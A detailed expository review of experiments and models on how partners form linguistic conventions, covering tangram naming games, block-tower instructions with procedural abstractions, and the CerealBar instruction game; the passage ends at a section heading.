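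Fay, Garrod, Roberts and Swoboda had already found something similar in 2010. As Hawkins and colleagues describe the experiment, people in communities of eight played a game similar to Pictionary, drawing concepts for a partner to identify from a list. Everyone played a series of repeated games with each of the other seven members in turn. At the first few changes of partner, people did not carry over the drawings they had agreed on before, much like the directors in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study, who described things in words. With later partners, their opening drawings increasingly resembled the simplified ones they had settled on earlier. However, the experiment had only four communities, and it is difficult to measure whether two drawings follow the same convention.

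Hawkins and colleagues therefore ran a larger test using words. They recruited 92 people online and divided them into 23 networks of four. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three members in turn, using text chat to describe four tangrams. Partners swapped roles after each block of four trials. Each partner had an avatar in a different colour, and players saw a notice on a waiting screen at every change, so they knew when they were talking to someone new.

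All three predictions about message length held. Messages to the same partner shrank by roughly 17% per block, if the analysis used natural logarithms. They grew by about half when the partner changed, but the opening descriptions for each new partner were around 18% shorter than those for the partner before.

Players' word choices also converged. Hawkins and colleagues checked whether two people's descriptions of the same figure shared at least one content word. Such matches became more common during the game between people who were not currently partners, and stayed common throughout between current partners. The result for current partners counts against complete pooling, in which players keep one record for everybody. Simulated players who did this kept using their old partner's words, and agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% after they changed partners.

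Shorter opening descriptions could also come from practice. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's directors used ten fewer words with a second partner who had no connection to the first, and a no-pooling model with some added practice would predict the same reduction. Hawkins and colleagues answer that practice would not make people in a network converge on the same words, or make different networks converge on different ones. This is a good reply to the idea that people merely get better at describing shapes, but it is less decisive against a simpler kind of carry-over, in which the words a person used last come to mind first. Someone who has just spent 16 trials saying "ghost" would probably include "ghost" in the next long description without any view about what the community calls the shape. To separate the effect of recent use from that of beliefs about the community, an experimenter could keep recent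 use constant and vary how many partners had understood the word.

Experience with one partner can help people form a convention with the next, even if they don't reuse the old one. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, used a wordless game in which pairs had to match each other's choice of colour and came to rely on an arbitrary ranking of the colours. When experienced players teamed up with a beginner, the new pairs formed a convention faster than before, but it was not the experienced player's old ranking. Unlike calling a tangram a ghost, which a stranger can often make sense of, an arbitrary ranking has no rationale for a beginner to recognise.

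### Larger groups and narrower channels

A director who addresses several people at once must find words they all understand. Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction structure constrains the emergence of conventions in group communication*, ran 313 online tangram games with 1,319 people, in which one director addressed between one and five matchers. They also varied how much the players could learn about each other. In the "thick" version, matchers could write messages, the same person directed throughout, and matchers saw what everyone had chosen. In the "thin" version, matchers could send only four emoji, the director changed every round, and feedback was limited.

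Descriptions became more efficient and choices more accurate in groups of every size, with both thick and thin channels. Small groups and groups with thick channels also converged strongly on naming conventions of their own, while large groups with thin channels struggled to. The thick and thin versions differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show whether the chat, the permanent director or the fuller feedback mattered most.

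The earlier report *Two's company but six is a crowd* (Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) covers 98 games and gives more detail on group size. Matchers could chat, but the director changed every round, and a matcher who chose wrongly did not learn the right answer. Each extra player added about 1.7 words to the director's description of a figure. Larger groups were just as accurate as smaller ones and shortened their descriptions at about the same rate, so the main difference was that their descriptions stayed longer.

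Larger groups also took longer to settle on their words. In two-player games, most of the content words in the final descriptions dated from the first or second round. In groups of five or six, more of them first appeared in the last round. Part of the difference between small and large groups arises because people in small groups direct more often, and experienced directors use fewer words. But group size still affected description length when Boyce and colleagues took this into account. Directors also used more words for a figure they had got wrong as a matcher in the previous round, presumably because they had never learned which figure the group's name belonged to.

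A few groups never found a name. One group of four described a figure by its geometry in every round, starting with the diamond on top, although nearly all the figures have a diamond for a head.

Not all studies find an effect of group size. In *Social Group Effects on the Emergence of Communicative Conventions and Language Complexity*, Atkinson, Mills and Smith compared groups of two and three people and found no lasting effect on how brief or transparent their conventions were. Adding a third person may be too small a change, since Boyce and colleagues found the clearest contrast between pairs with thick channels and much larger groups with thin ones.

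Changing partners can help people find a better way of talking. *Instituting interaction* discusses an experiment in which players guided each other through mazes. They started by describing routes or shapes in the maze. Some later switched to coordinates such as "A1", which were efficient and worked in mazes of any shape. Communities whose members kept changing partners arrived at coordinates more often than pairs who stayed together. Private names suit two people who share a history, but a system that newcomers can work out is more useful to people whose next partner may not share that history.

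### Can outsiders understand the names?

Directors who return to long descriptions for a stranger seem to assume that the stranger would not understand the short ones. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, tested this assumption with messages from the 2024 games. They showed 60 people transcripts from the first and last rounds, out of order and from many different groups, and asked them to pick the figure each one described. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

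Outsiders found descriptions from the last round only slightly harder to understand than those from the first, and in games with thin channels even that difference mostly disappeared. The figure being described affected difficulty more than the round or the type of game did. Outsiders had the most trouble with descriptions unlike those of other groups, although Boyce and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

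In another test, each outsider saw one whole game, chosen from ten whose names looked especially private. Outsiders did better when the messages were in their original order than when they were shuffled. The original matchers did better still, though they may also have been trying harder.

So the names are less arbitrary than the partner-switch experiment might suggest. They are shortened descriptions of resemblances that other people can often see. This fits CHAI, in which a pair starts from expectations shared with everyone else and moves away from them as evidence accumulates. Directors still have reason to be cautious with strangers, because a name that works 62% of the time is a poor choice for someone used to making errors on 2% of figures.

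### Simpler explanations

In CHAI, speakers must keep track of every lexicon that each partner might have. Priming is a much simpler idea, in which hearing or using a word makes it easier to use again. In the best-known version, by Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, partners who prime each other's words and grammar come to understand things the same way without reasoning about each other.

Priming explains why partners repeat words, but not why their descriptions get shorter. If both have just used a ten-word description, priming should make all ten words more likely next time. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that descriptions shrink even when the listener only signals success, which gives the director no words to repeat. Priming alone also would not make directors expand their descriptions for a new partner, since the old words are still fresh in memory. Some memory theories allow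 the partner's identity to cue certain words. Such a theory might describe how the brain carries out something like CHAI, and Hawkins and colleagues present the two as compatible.

Another possible explanation is that people reuse whatever worked last time. Many simulations of how groups come to share a language use a similar rule, making a message more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. But this rule would preserve a long description that worked. Some researchers have addressed this by having simulated speakers occasionally drop a random word. If people did this, they would also shorten descriptions that they repeat for an imaginary partner. In a 1992 experiment by Hupet and Chantraine they did not, and some of their descriptions grew longer. Random dropping also doesn't fit well with the finding that tangram directors tend to drop whole phrases.

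The case against simple rules is weaker for which meanings a pair settles on. In a further experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, pairs had to communicate with single made-up words such as "niwa". Each of the eight objects closely resembled one other object. Two, for instance, were blue squares in different shades. Players always had to tell similar objects apart in one condition (38 pairs after exclusions) and never had to in another (36 pairs).

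Pairs who had to make fine distinctions used an average of 8.3 different words per block, about one for each object, while pairs who did not used 5.5. At the end, players in the pairs that did not need fine distinctions reported an average of 2.3 words that covered two objects, such as one word for both blue squares, compared with 0.04 for the other players. CHAI predicts this difference, because a matcher who hears "niwa" when both blue squares are present can infer that the director does not use it for both. A rule that weakens a word's links to all other objects whenever the word succeeds with one can produce much the same result, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. They object that such a rule has to be added by hand, whereas in CHAI the effect follows from assuming that speakers try to be informative.

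The strongest evidence for CHAI is therefore the pattern across partners. Hawkins and colleagues simulated the network game with many different settings, and only partial pooling consistently produced both longer messages after a change of partner and shorter opening messages as partners accumulated. However, they compared partial pooling only with versions of CHAI that had one level removed. They did not simulate a model of priming with partner cues, so the argument against that alternative relies on reasoning rather than a comparison of predictions.

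### Where the model falls short

The simulations use tiny vocabularies. The network version has two objects and four words, each meaning exactly one object, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible lexicons. With twelve tangrams and a hundred words, there would be 12¹⁰⁰ possible lexicons, a number with 108 digits. In the experiment with made-up words, people had sixteen words but the simulated players had only eight, because more would have taken too much computing. Hawkins and colleagues call the full calculation intractable and suggest approximating it with neural networks that adjust a little after each exchange with a partner.

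Simulations with small vocabularies also miss part of what people do. A simulated director starts with all the available words and learns which of them work, while human directors come up with new ones, like the pair who first called a figure "portrait" in the third block. The model also has little grammar. Both words in a two-word message apply to the object, so the model cannot distinguish "a skater with two arms out" from a loose list of the same words.

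The simulated results match the direction of the human results better than their size. With the made-up words, for example, human pairs who had to make fine distinctions learned more slowly than the simulated pairs, perhaps because people forgot words or lost interest.

RSA's account of how speakers and listeners reason may describe an average that fits few individuals. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* discusses an experiment by Franke and Degen in which 51 people had to work out which object a message meant. They chose the intended object on 77% of simple trials and 57% of trials that took more reasoning. But within each type of trial, most people either chose the intended object at least three-quarters of the time or did no better than chance.

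Partners can also agree on a meaning without learning it from past trials. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, gave partners a wordless task with very few possible signals. The same signal could convey opposite messages on successive trials, because both partners worked out what would make most sense in the new situation. A model that gradually builds a lexicon for each partner would have difficulty accounting for such quick reversals.

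CHAI also depends on good feedback. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* explains that partners can observe each other's words but not their meanings, so any account of how conventions form needs some way for partners to learn what a message was about. In CHAI's simulations, both partners see the intended object and the matcher's choice after every trial, but in ordinary conversation a misunderstanding may stay hidden until long afterwards.

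Finally, the speaker in these models has only one object to identify and can benefit only by using fewer words, whereas an instructor can also ask the follower to do more. Hawkins and colleagues add that partners can use names they have already learned to form new ones, as when people who build block towers together start to name whole sequences of steps.

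## Block towers: instructions become more abstract

A new cook may need to hear how much butter to melt and when to stir in the flour, while an experienced one only needs to hear "make a roux". The shorter instruction works because the experienced cook already knows the steps that "roux" stands for. A single name for a sequence of steps is called a procedural abstraction. *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) begins with this example and then describes a building game in which partners had to develop such names for themselves.

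The game had twelve trials, in four rounds of three. In each trial, the instructor saw two block towers side by side, and the follower tried to rebuild them on an empty grid. Each tower had four domino-shaped blocks, two upright and two lying flat. There were only three different towers, and each pair appeared once per round, so each tower came up eight times.

Players took turns. The instructor sent one message of up to 100 characters, then the follower placed one or more blocks, which stayed in place for the rest of the trial. Followers could not write back, but instructors watched them place each block, so they learned immediately whether each message had worked. After each trial, both players saw how the finished towers differed from the originals.

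### From blocks to towers

McCarthy and colleagues analysed 49 pairs recruited on Mechanical Turk. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an online study that appears to reanalyse the same data, so it doesn't count as a replication. It has the same number of pairs, and its figure for how far their vocabularies diverged matches the one in McCarthy and colleagues' 2021 paper to three decimal places. It also reports that 73 pairs took part and that 24 were excluded because they built too inaccurately or because a player reported being confused or not fluent in English. The results therefore describe pairs who coped well with the task.

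These pairs had little room to become more accurate. McCarthy and colleagues scored each reconstruction with F1, a measure of overlap that equals 1 for a perfect copy and falls when blocks are missing or extra. The average was 0.88 in the first round, which is roughly one block out of place, and 0.98 in the last. Instructors also used about eleven fewer words per scene each round and sent fewer messages. Since every scene had eight blocks, effort per goal fell as well.

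Much of the reduction in length came from naming whole towers. In the first round, one instruction read "two blocks placed horizontally side by side. one spot from left". By the last round, an instruction for the same scene began "upside down U one spot from left". Across all pairs, words such as "block" and "horizontal" became rarer, while "shape" and "C" became more common. Tangram directors often shortened a description by leaving out phrases, but leaving words out of "two blocks placed horizontally" cannot produce "upside down U". The instructor has to see the blocks as one shape and find a new word for it.

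Annotators who did not know the hypotheses counted how often each instructor referred to single blocks and to whole towers. From the first round to the last, references to blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per scene, and references to towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. If each tower name stands for four blocks, the references in the last round cover 3.6 + 4 × 1.1 = 8 blocks, the number in a scene. In the first round they cover 9.7, which suggests that instructors described some towers twice, first block by block and then by name. One instructor ended a list of blocks with "to form a long looking C". The count is rough, because instructors also used towers as landmarks, as in "three spots to right of the C". But it does show that after four rounds instructors were still describing about half of each scene block by block.

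Different pairs' word choices also became less alike. McCarthy and colleagues compared each pair's word frequencies with every other pair's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two pairs use the same words at the same rates and reaches its maximum when they have no words in common. The average divergence rose by 0.080 between the first round and the last. Shorter instructions could explain part of this rise, because small samples of words tend to differ more than large ones even when they come from the same vocabulary.

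### A library of building routines

McCarthy and colleagues model the change in two stages. A player first learns which steps belong together, and the instructor then decides whether to give them a name. The first stage uses library learning, a method from computer science in which a program saves useful sequences of commands as new commands. The library starts with commands for placing a horizontal block, placing a vertical block, and moving the hand left or right by a given number of squares, which are enough to build any tower.

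After each trial, the model considers adding a new routine f to the library L, and gives each possible addition a probability:

P(L ∪ {f} | T₁, …, T_N) ∝ P(L ∪ {f}) · Π P(Tₙ | L ∪ {f})

where

P(L ∪ {f}) = exp(−w · size(L ∪ {f}))

P(Tₙ | L ∪ {f}) = exp(−MDL(Tₙ | L ∪ {f}))

T₁ to T_N are the scenes so far. MDL stands for minimum description length, here the length of the shortest program that builds a scene with the commands in the library. The size of the library is the number of commands in it, and w is the price of each command. Taking logarithms turns this into a simple test. Adding a routine beats adding nothing when

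Σ [MDL(Tₙ | L) − MDL(Tₙ | L ∪ {f})] > w

In other words, the steps that the routine would have saved on all past scenes must add up to more than w.

Suppose a routine for the C-shaped tower replaces four block placements with one command. Ignoring hand movements, it saves three steps each time the tower appears. The total saving exceeds w, the penalty for storing the routine, at the tower's first appearance if w is 1.5, at the second if w is 3.2, and at the fourth if w is 9.6. Each tower appears twice per round, so the highest penalty delays the routine until the end of the second round. McCarthy and colleagues ran simulations with these three values of w. The model learned routines for whole towers at all three, but much later at the highest. With w at 0, there would be no penalty for storing every scene as a single routine.

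The model always learned smaller pieces, such as the two blocks at the lower left of both the "L" and the "C", before it learned any whole tower, but human instructors rarely named such pieces. McCarthy and colleagues could not tell whether people fail to see them as units or see them and choose not to mention them.

### When to risk a name

Once the library contains a routine for a tower, the instructor has several ways to describe the same scene. One is a program of eight block placements, and another combines two tower routines. The model scores each option by extending the RSA speaker, which weighs the chance of being understood against effort:

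U(u, Tᵏ; T*) = (1 − β) · Σ ln P_L(tᵢᵏ | u) − β · |Tᵏ|

P(u, Tᵏ | T*) ∝ exp(α · U(u, Tᵏ; T*))

T* is the scene, Tᵏ is one program for building it, and |Tᵏ| is the number of steps in that program. P_L(tᵢᵏ | u) is the probability that the follower carries out step i correctly after hearing the instruction u. The weight β sets how much the instructor cares about saving steps, and α sets how closely the choice follows the scores. (McCarthy and colleagues print a minus sign before α, but that would make the worst instructions the most likely.)

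The table shows scores for three ways of describing a scene when β is 0.1, assuming the follower understands each block placement, and each move from one tower to the other, 99% of the time. For simplicity, it leaves out the smaller hand movements between blocks.

| Instruction | Steps | Score if each label works 50% of the time | Score if each label works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight blocks | 8 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
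| One tower label, one move, four blocks | 6 | −1.27 | −0.74 |
| Two tower labels, one move | 3 | −1.56 | −0.50 |

The eight-block score, for example, is 0.9 × 8 × ln 0.99 − 0.1 × 8 = −0.87. When each label has only a 50% chance of working, the long instruction scores best, even though two labels would save five steps. The two labels score best when that chance is 90%, and they tie with the long instruction at about 73%.

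The middle row may help explain why instructors were still describing so many blocks in the last round. If one tower has an obvious name that works 90% of the time and the other has a name that works only 50% of the time, naming both would score −1.03, which is worse than listing all eight blocks. The best choice is to name the first tower and list the blocks of the second, which would score −0.74.

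In the model, new labels have no meaning at first. With two routines and two labels, the instructor initially estimates a 50% chance of being understood, then updates that estimate by watching what the follower builds, as in CHAI. If the library contains more routines, a new label could mean more things, so the starting chance is lower.

McCarthy and colleagues found that simulated instructors with β above 0.5 always used the shortest program they had. By the third round they had given up nearly all block-by-block instructions, although this caused more building errors. With β at 0, simulated instructors kept listing blocks even after they had learned the tower routines. People's behaviour fell in between and was closest to the simulation with β at 0.3. At that value, the instructor in the example would prefer the labels to the long instruction once the labels worked 33% of the time, so even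 an untested pair would be worth the risk. People who care this much about effort would be slow to name towers mainly because they had not yet come to see them as units, or because they had many possible names to choose from.

The scoring rule may also explain why people seldom name pieces of towers. With β at 0.1, a label for two blocks saves only one step and is worth using only if it works at least 88% of the time, while a label for a four-block tower saves three steps and needs to work at least 69% of the time. English also has names for the whole towers, such as "C" and "L", but none for their lower left corners. The model does not include that advantage because it treats all new labels alike.

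Two other simplifications matter for real partners. The simulated instructor and follower always learn the same routines at the same moment, whereas one person may notice the "C" before the other does. Human instructors also often referred back to an earlier trial when they began to name whole towers, which the simulated instructors could not do.

### Saving useful parts without a partner

People may learn some of these routines just from building. In *Cognitive Consequences of Physical Assembly*, McCarthy (2024) found that individuals who practise building become faster and more accurate, and follow more consistent procedures.

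Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, observed library learning more directly in 30 people who worked alone. Participants built 14 patterns on a computer from lines, squares and other simple shapes, which they could combine, flip or subtract. They could also save any intermediate result. The share of steps that used a saved part rose from 21% on the first pattern to 87% on the last. The patterns also became harder, so part of this rise reflects a greater need for saved parts. A search program without a library solved only the first six patterns within its computing limit, while one that saved each finished pattern solved all 14.

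Participants increasingly saved the same parts as each other. On the first seven patterns, 53% to 64% of the people who saved parts chose the most popular one. On several later patterns, more than 80% did. In the tower game, by contrast, pairs' vocabularies diverged, so people can evidently agree on which things to treat as units and still call them by different names.

The library formula in the tower model counts only scenes the player has already built. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* that people also save parts for tasks they expect to face later. Their first experiment appears to use the same 30 participants as the study by Zhao and colleagues. The second had 30 new participants and 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden part, but none offered a shortcut to another, so saving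 finished patterns was of little use.

In the second experiment, the parts people saved most often suited the full series of patterns better than those chosen by either a model that compressed only past solutions or GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since overtaken. People's solutions stayed between three and five steps long, even as the patterns became more complex. But Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so their evidence for foresight is indirect. They also pooled the choices of all 30 people, which removes many individual mistakes and may make a typical person look more far-sighted than they are.

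If people do look ahead, an instructor could have reason to name a tower the first time it appears. Naming it takes a few extra words at first but saves many more if the tower appears again. A name may also help with towers that are only partly familiar. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) similarly predicts that a new melody will be easier to learn if it contains a routine the learner already has.

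### Building with speech and gesture

Instructors in the online game could only type, but Maeda and colleagues also ran a laboratory study in which 20 pairs used speech and gesture to build with real LEGO blocks. The partners wore augmented-reality headsets in separate rooms. The instructor saw a virtual tower and recorded a message of up to two minutes. The follower then replayed the instructor's voice while watching virtual copies of the instructor's hands move over the table. After each step, the instructor received a photograph of the result and could send a correction.

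Each of the three towers was made of three blocks. Two looked like the letters "C" and "L", and the third was a more complicated shape that the researchers called a tree. Each tower appeared once in each of four rounds, always in a new position and orientation. The success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the last. On average, messages became about 13 seconds shorter with each round, and followers finished building about 20 seconds sooner.

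Instructors began using tower names early, most of them in the first round. At first, they tended to put the name near the end of the message, after describing the blocks. This first message defined the name, much as some users teach a machine a new command by spelling out its steps. In later rounds, the name moved towards the beginning. Tower instructions took up 12% of speaking time in the first round and 27% in the last. As in the online game, block instructions remained common even after pairs had names for the towers.

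Pairs chose different names here too. Most called the first tower "C", but some said "alligator" or "crocodile". Instructors called the third tower "T" or "cross" far more often than "tree". They also used more words to describe it than they did for the other towers, although the gap narrowed over the rounds.

The followers' actions changed along with the instructions. In the first round, 19 of the 20 followers placed the blocks on the grid one at a time. By the last round, 11 of them assembled the whole tower first and then set it down. A follower who does this has learned to connect the tower's name with a single building routine as well as a meaning. The tower model assumes that both players change in this way, but the online study measured the change only in the instructor's language.

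A name like "C" describes a tower's shape but not its position or orientation. In the last round, instructors more often conveyed these details with both words and gestures, even when either would have been enough. Maeda and colleagues think instructors were emphasizing what had changed, since the shapes recurred in new positions and orientations. The increase was statistically clear for position but not for orientation.

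Part of the increase may have a simpler explanation. In the first round, instructors had usually given the position of every block before they named the tower, so they did not need to give the position again. Once the name replaced the list of blocks, they had to give the position along with the name. To separate this explanation from emphasis on change, an experimenter could keep some towers in the same place throughout and see whether instructors still mentioned their position.

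When describing where single blocks should go, eight of the 20 instructors moved towards vague phrases such as "here" together with a gesture, while four relied more and more on words alone. Maeda and colleagues extend the tower model to cover both groups by giving words and gestures separate costs. The simulations match people's behaviour closely, but the researchers chose the costs for the first and last rounds by fitting them to that behaviour. The match therefore shows that changing costs could produce both habits, but not what made the costs change.

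### Two artificial players

Thomas, Silvi and colleagues (2024) object that the 2021 model fixes the meaning of messages in advance and explicitly limits the size of the library. In their system, *PACE* (Procedural Abstractions for Communicating Efficiently), two artificial players develop a language from scratch. The players are small neural networks trained only for this game, not language models.

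Thomas and colleagues expanded the set of shapes from three to 31, all resembling letters of the alphabet. The instructor begins with two commands, one for a horizontal block and one for a vertical block. A neural network turns each command into a symbol, and the follower's network predicts from that symbol how the grid should change. Both players receive the position automatically, so they don't have to communicate it. After 40 passes through the training scenes, the instructor adds the routine that would shorten its programs most, and the cycle repeats.

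The instructor now has both long and short programs for some scenes. It scores a program p by multiplying together the values of its commands:

Q(p) = Π γ · Q(aᵢ), with γ = 0.99

A command's value is a running estimate of how often the follower understands it. After each attempt, the value moves halfway towards 1 if the follower understood the command and halfway towards 0 if not. Taking the logarithm of Q(p) gives nearly the same rule as in the tower model: each command adds the logarithm of its value and subtracts about 0.01. This penalty is so small that PACE is slow to adopt new names. If each block command has a value of 0.99, two shape names score higher than eight block commands only when each name has a value above 0.93. A new name starts at 0 and needs four successes in a row to pass that threshold.

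With a starting value of 0, the instructor tries new names only when it picks a program at random, which it does 10% of the time. Thomas and colleagues also tested a starting value of 1, which made the instructor use names before the follower had learned them and led to more errors.

PACE shortened its programs from an average of 9.95 commands to 4.92. A version that always chose the shortest program shortened them further, but its accuracy dropped sharply each time a new name arrived. It recovered from the early drops but not the later ones, and its performance kept getting worse. PACE's drops were smaller, and it eventually stopped adopting new names even though nothing limited their number. When Thomas and colleagues tested possible names one at a time, the players adopted nearly all of them while the language was small and few once it had grown. By then, most of the remaining names would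 have saved too little to be worth learning.

Like people, the artificial players moved gradually from blocks to larger units and kept using both, but they had far more practice. They worked through about 744,000 scenes (930 training scenes, 40 passes per cycle, 20 cycles), while each human pair built twelve. People can manage with so few because a follower who has never heard "upside down U" in this game can still guess what it means. In PACE, a new symbol has no familiar meaning, so the follower has to learn it by trial and error. Training also adjusts the two networks together and uses the follower's errors to change the instructor's symbols directly, whereas human instructors have to work out for themselves what went wrong.

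PACE also named parts of shapes, which people rarely did. By the end, about 40% of its commands stood for whole shapes and about 20% for parts. The players kept a name for two stacked upright blocks, which occur in many of the 31 shapes. They tried and then abandoned a name for a sideways "H", which was more than 20 times rarer. The difference from people may therefore come from the shapes rather than the players. People had only three towers to build, so they had little to gain from naming parts, and they might do so too if they had to build 31 shapes that share parts.

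## CerealBar: instructions get longer as followers improve

Pairs in the tower game always had eight blocks to place, so an accurate pair could improve only by using fewer words and messages. In CerealBar the amount of work is open-ended. Each set of cards earns a point and more turns to collect the next one, so an instructor with a fast, reliable follower can try to get more done instead of saying less. Effenberger and colleagues found that instructions grew longer as scores rose, and concluded that instructors were putting more goals into each instruction because followers had become more skilled. The recorded games are fairly clear evidence that later instructions asked for more work, but weaker evidence of the reason.

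### How a game runs

The two players take turns moving around a landscape of roads, trees, buildings, lakes and ice. A player selects a card by stepping on it and deselects it by stepping on it again. A set counts only if no other cards are selected, so a wrongly selected card blocks the set until one of the players goes back to deselect that card.

Suhr and colleagues gave the instructor five steps per turn and the follower ten, so that instructors would delegate bigger jobs, such as fetching several cards in one turn or a distant card. The instructor has 45 seconds per turn to move, plan and write, and the follower has 15 seconds to act. While writing, the instructor can check what the follower sees, which helps them use phrases like "in front of you".

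Both players start with six turns. Each set earns them extra turns, though fewer each time, and no game can exceed 65 turns. The game ends if a pair scores nothing in its first six turns, while a good pair may play for half an hour. Suhr and colleagues paid the players, who were Mechanical Turk workers, a fee for each game plus a bonus for each point. The bonus per point increased as the score went up. Instructors and followers earned the same.

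Writing an instruction or marking one as finished uses no steps. An instructor can also queue several instructions in one turn. "Get the red square" followed by "get the green stars" therefore uses no more steps than a single instruction asking for both. *CB2*, which describes the game's successor, explains that the designers chose this rule to reduce the turn system's influence on the language.

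### What changed over 795 games

Suhr and colleagues recorded 1,202 games between people to train an AI follower. Effenberger and colleagues later analysed 795 of these games, with 17,524 instructions. They put the games in chronological order and divided them into ten groups of 79 or 80. About 40 people played in each group, averaging roughly four games each, and roles were assigned at random in each game. The table compares the first group with the last. Tokens are words and punctuation marks, and a card event is selecting or deselecting one card.

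| Measure | First group | Last group |
|---|---|---|
| Sets collected per game | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Tokens per instruction | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Vocabulary (different tokens used) | 752 | 1,070 |
| Instructions per card event | 0.879 | 0.783 |
| Tokens per card event | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Shortest route for an instruction, in steps | 6.66 | 7.97 |
| Followers' wasted steps per instruction | 3.67 | 2.36 |
| Deselections as a share of card events | 7.9% | 4.5% |

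The rise in scores exaggerates how much better the players became, because each set a pair collects gives them more turns in which to collect another. Wasted steps are a fairer measure. For each completed instruction, Effenberger and colleagues found the shortest route that started and ended where the follower did and passed over the same cards, then counted the follower's extra steps. Followers wasted fewer steps in the last group, even though their routes had become longer.

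The shortest route and the wasted steps add up to about 10.3 steps per instruction in both groups. Followers therefore walked as far as before, but 77% of their steps were useful, up from 64%. A follower has ten steps per turn, so instructors may have been asking for as much as they expected to fit in one turn, and that amount grew as followers wasted fewer steps. The closeness of 10.3 to ten could also be a coincidence. Suhr and colleagues report a lower average of 8.5 follower actions per instruction for a larger set of games, and followers often needed more than one turn to finish an instruction.

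The example instructions that Effenberger and colleagues chose show the change in an extreme form. An instructor in the first group wrote "get the card in front", and one in the fifth wrote "Collect the green square card in front of you." An instructor in the last group wrote "turn around on the trail, go straight and get 2 green circles", then in the same message sent the follower further along the trail, to the right side of a glacier, for a black triangle. That message uses 29 words for two cards, nearly three times as many words per card as the first example, which uses five words for one.

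### More cards and longer routes

The averages show the same pattern, but much less dramatically. Inverting the figures for instructions per card event gives 1.14 card events per instruction in the first group and 1.28 in the last, an increase of 12%. Tokens per card event rose from 9.9 to a peak of 11.8 and then fell to 10.7. Effort per goal therefore fell when measured in instructions but rose slightly when measured in words. In slides about the study, Effenberger and colleagues state that instructors needed fewer words per card event over time, which is true only compared with the peak.

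They suggest that followers needed more detailed instructions at first, while instructors were still finding out how much to say, and that conventions later made some of the detail unnecessary. If so, the later fall is CerealBar's counterpart to the shortening of tangram descriptions. But tokens per card event fell by only 9% from their peak, while Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors cut their words per figure by 80%.

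The extra words per card may simply reflect longer routes. Instructions in the first group used 1.79 tokens for each step of the shortest route (11.9 / 6.66), and those in the last group used 1.77 (14.1 / 7.97). These ratios of averages are rough, but they suggest that instructions grew about in proportion to the routes.

The routes are also better evidence than the card events that instructors were asking for more, because the routes measure only what followers did. The count of card events probably includes cards that instructors picked up themselves. The 795 games averaged 22.0 instructions and 8.8 sets. That many sets take at least 26.4 cards, so there were at most 0.83 instructions per card, which is in the middle of the range that Effenberger and colleagues report. If their count included only followers' cards, followers must have collected nearly all the cards, although the game lets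 instructors fetch nearby ones. If it included instructors' cards too, instructions per card event could have fallen partly because instructors were collecting more cards on their own.

Effenberger and colleagues found no significant change in the number of instructions queued at the start of followers' turns. A longer queue would have suggested that instructors were also improving by planning further ahead. The average number of instructions left at the end of those turns fell from 0.69 to 0.59. Followers were completing more of the instructions they were given, and instructors were fitting the additional work into individual instructions rather than queuing more of them.

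### Sentence structure and names

To see whether the grammar changed too, Effenberger and colleagues drew dependency trees like those that Hawkins and colleagues used for tangram descriptions. They measured three things:

- depth, the longest chain of links from the main word downwards
- width, the largest number of words attached directly to any one word
- branching factor, the average number of words attached to each word that has any

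Longer sentences tend to have bigger trees, so they divided each value by the average for instructions of the same length. A value of 1 is therefore average for that length.

"Take the green card with 3 symbols in front of you" has a depth of 1.58 and a width of 0.66, because each phrase attaches to the one before. Another instructor told the follower to go to a blue card, not pick it up, and continue past it. That instruction is shallower and wider, with a depth of 0.79 and a width of 1.26. Over the ten groups, average width rose from 0.941 to 0.987 and the branching factor from 0.934 to 1.00, while depth did not change significantly. Later instructions thus placed more elements side by side, possibly because instructors strung more commands together or added more details about the same card or place.

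Conjunctions such as "and" and "once" also became more common, rising from 6.0% to 6.7% of tokens. Effenberger and colleagues quote an instruction that begins "once you get that card, turn around and go left". They also report that the share of instructions containing a conjunction rose from about 5% to 7%, but this cannot be right if the token figures are. If 6% of tokens are conjunctions, a 12-token instruction contains 0.7 of them on average, so if only 5% of instructions contained any, each of those would need about 14. Effenberger and colleagues use this doubtful share to link conjunctions to the number of goals, reporting a correlation of −0.82 between it and the number of instructions per card event. Even with sound figures, a correlation across ten groups in order of time would be weak evidence, since any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be correlated.

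The larger vocabulary is also hard to interpret, because people use a wider range of words when they write more. A game with 3.8 sets takes about 10 instructions at 0.879 instructions per card, and a game with 12.3 sets takes about 29 at 0.783. The last group therefore probably contained around three times as much text as the first, which could alone account for the 42% larger vocabulary.

Private names like "the J" or "the ice skater" did not develop much. Effenberger and colleagues attribute this to the cards and landmarks, which people could already name without much ambiguity. Instructors had few words to cut from a phrase like "the red square", and they did not gradually drop modifiers as tangram directors did. A private name for a place would also soon have stopped being useful, because each game had a new, randomly generated landscape and often a new partner.

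Instructors did change which landmarks they mentioned. The share of instructions that referred to ice rose from 0.6% to 2.2%, and the share that referred to buildings rose from 5.6% to 7.3%. References to trees and other plants stayed about as common as before. Trees are everywhere in the game, so it takes more words to identify one than to identify a glacier or a particular house. Tangram directors similarly kept the words that applied to the fewest figures. Unlike the tangram directors' words, "the glacier" makes sense to any English speaker, so an instructor who learns to use it can use it with every partner.

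### Why combine goals?

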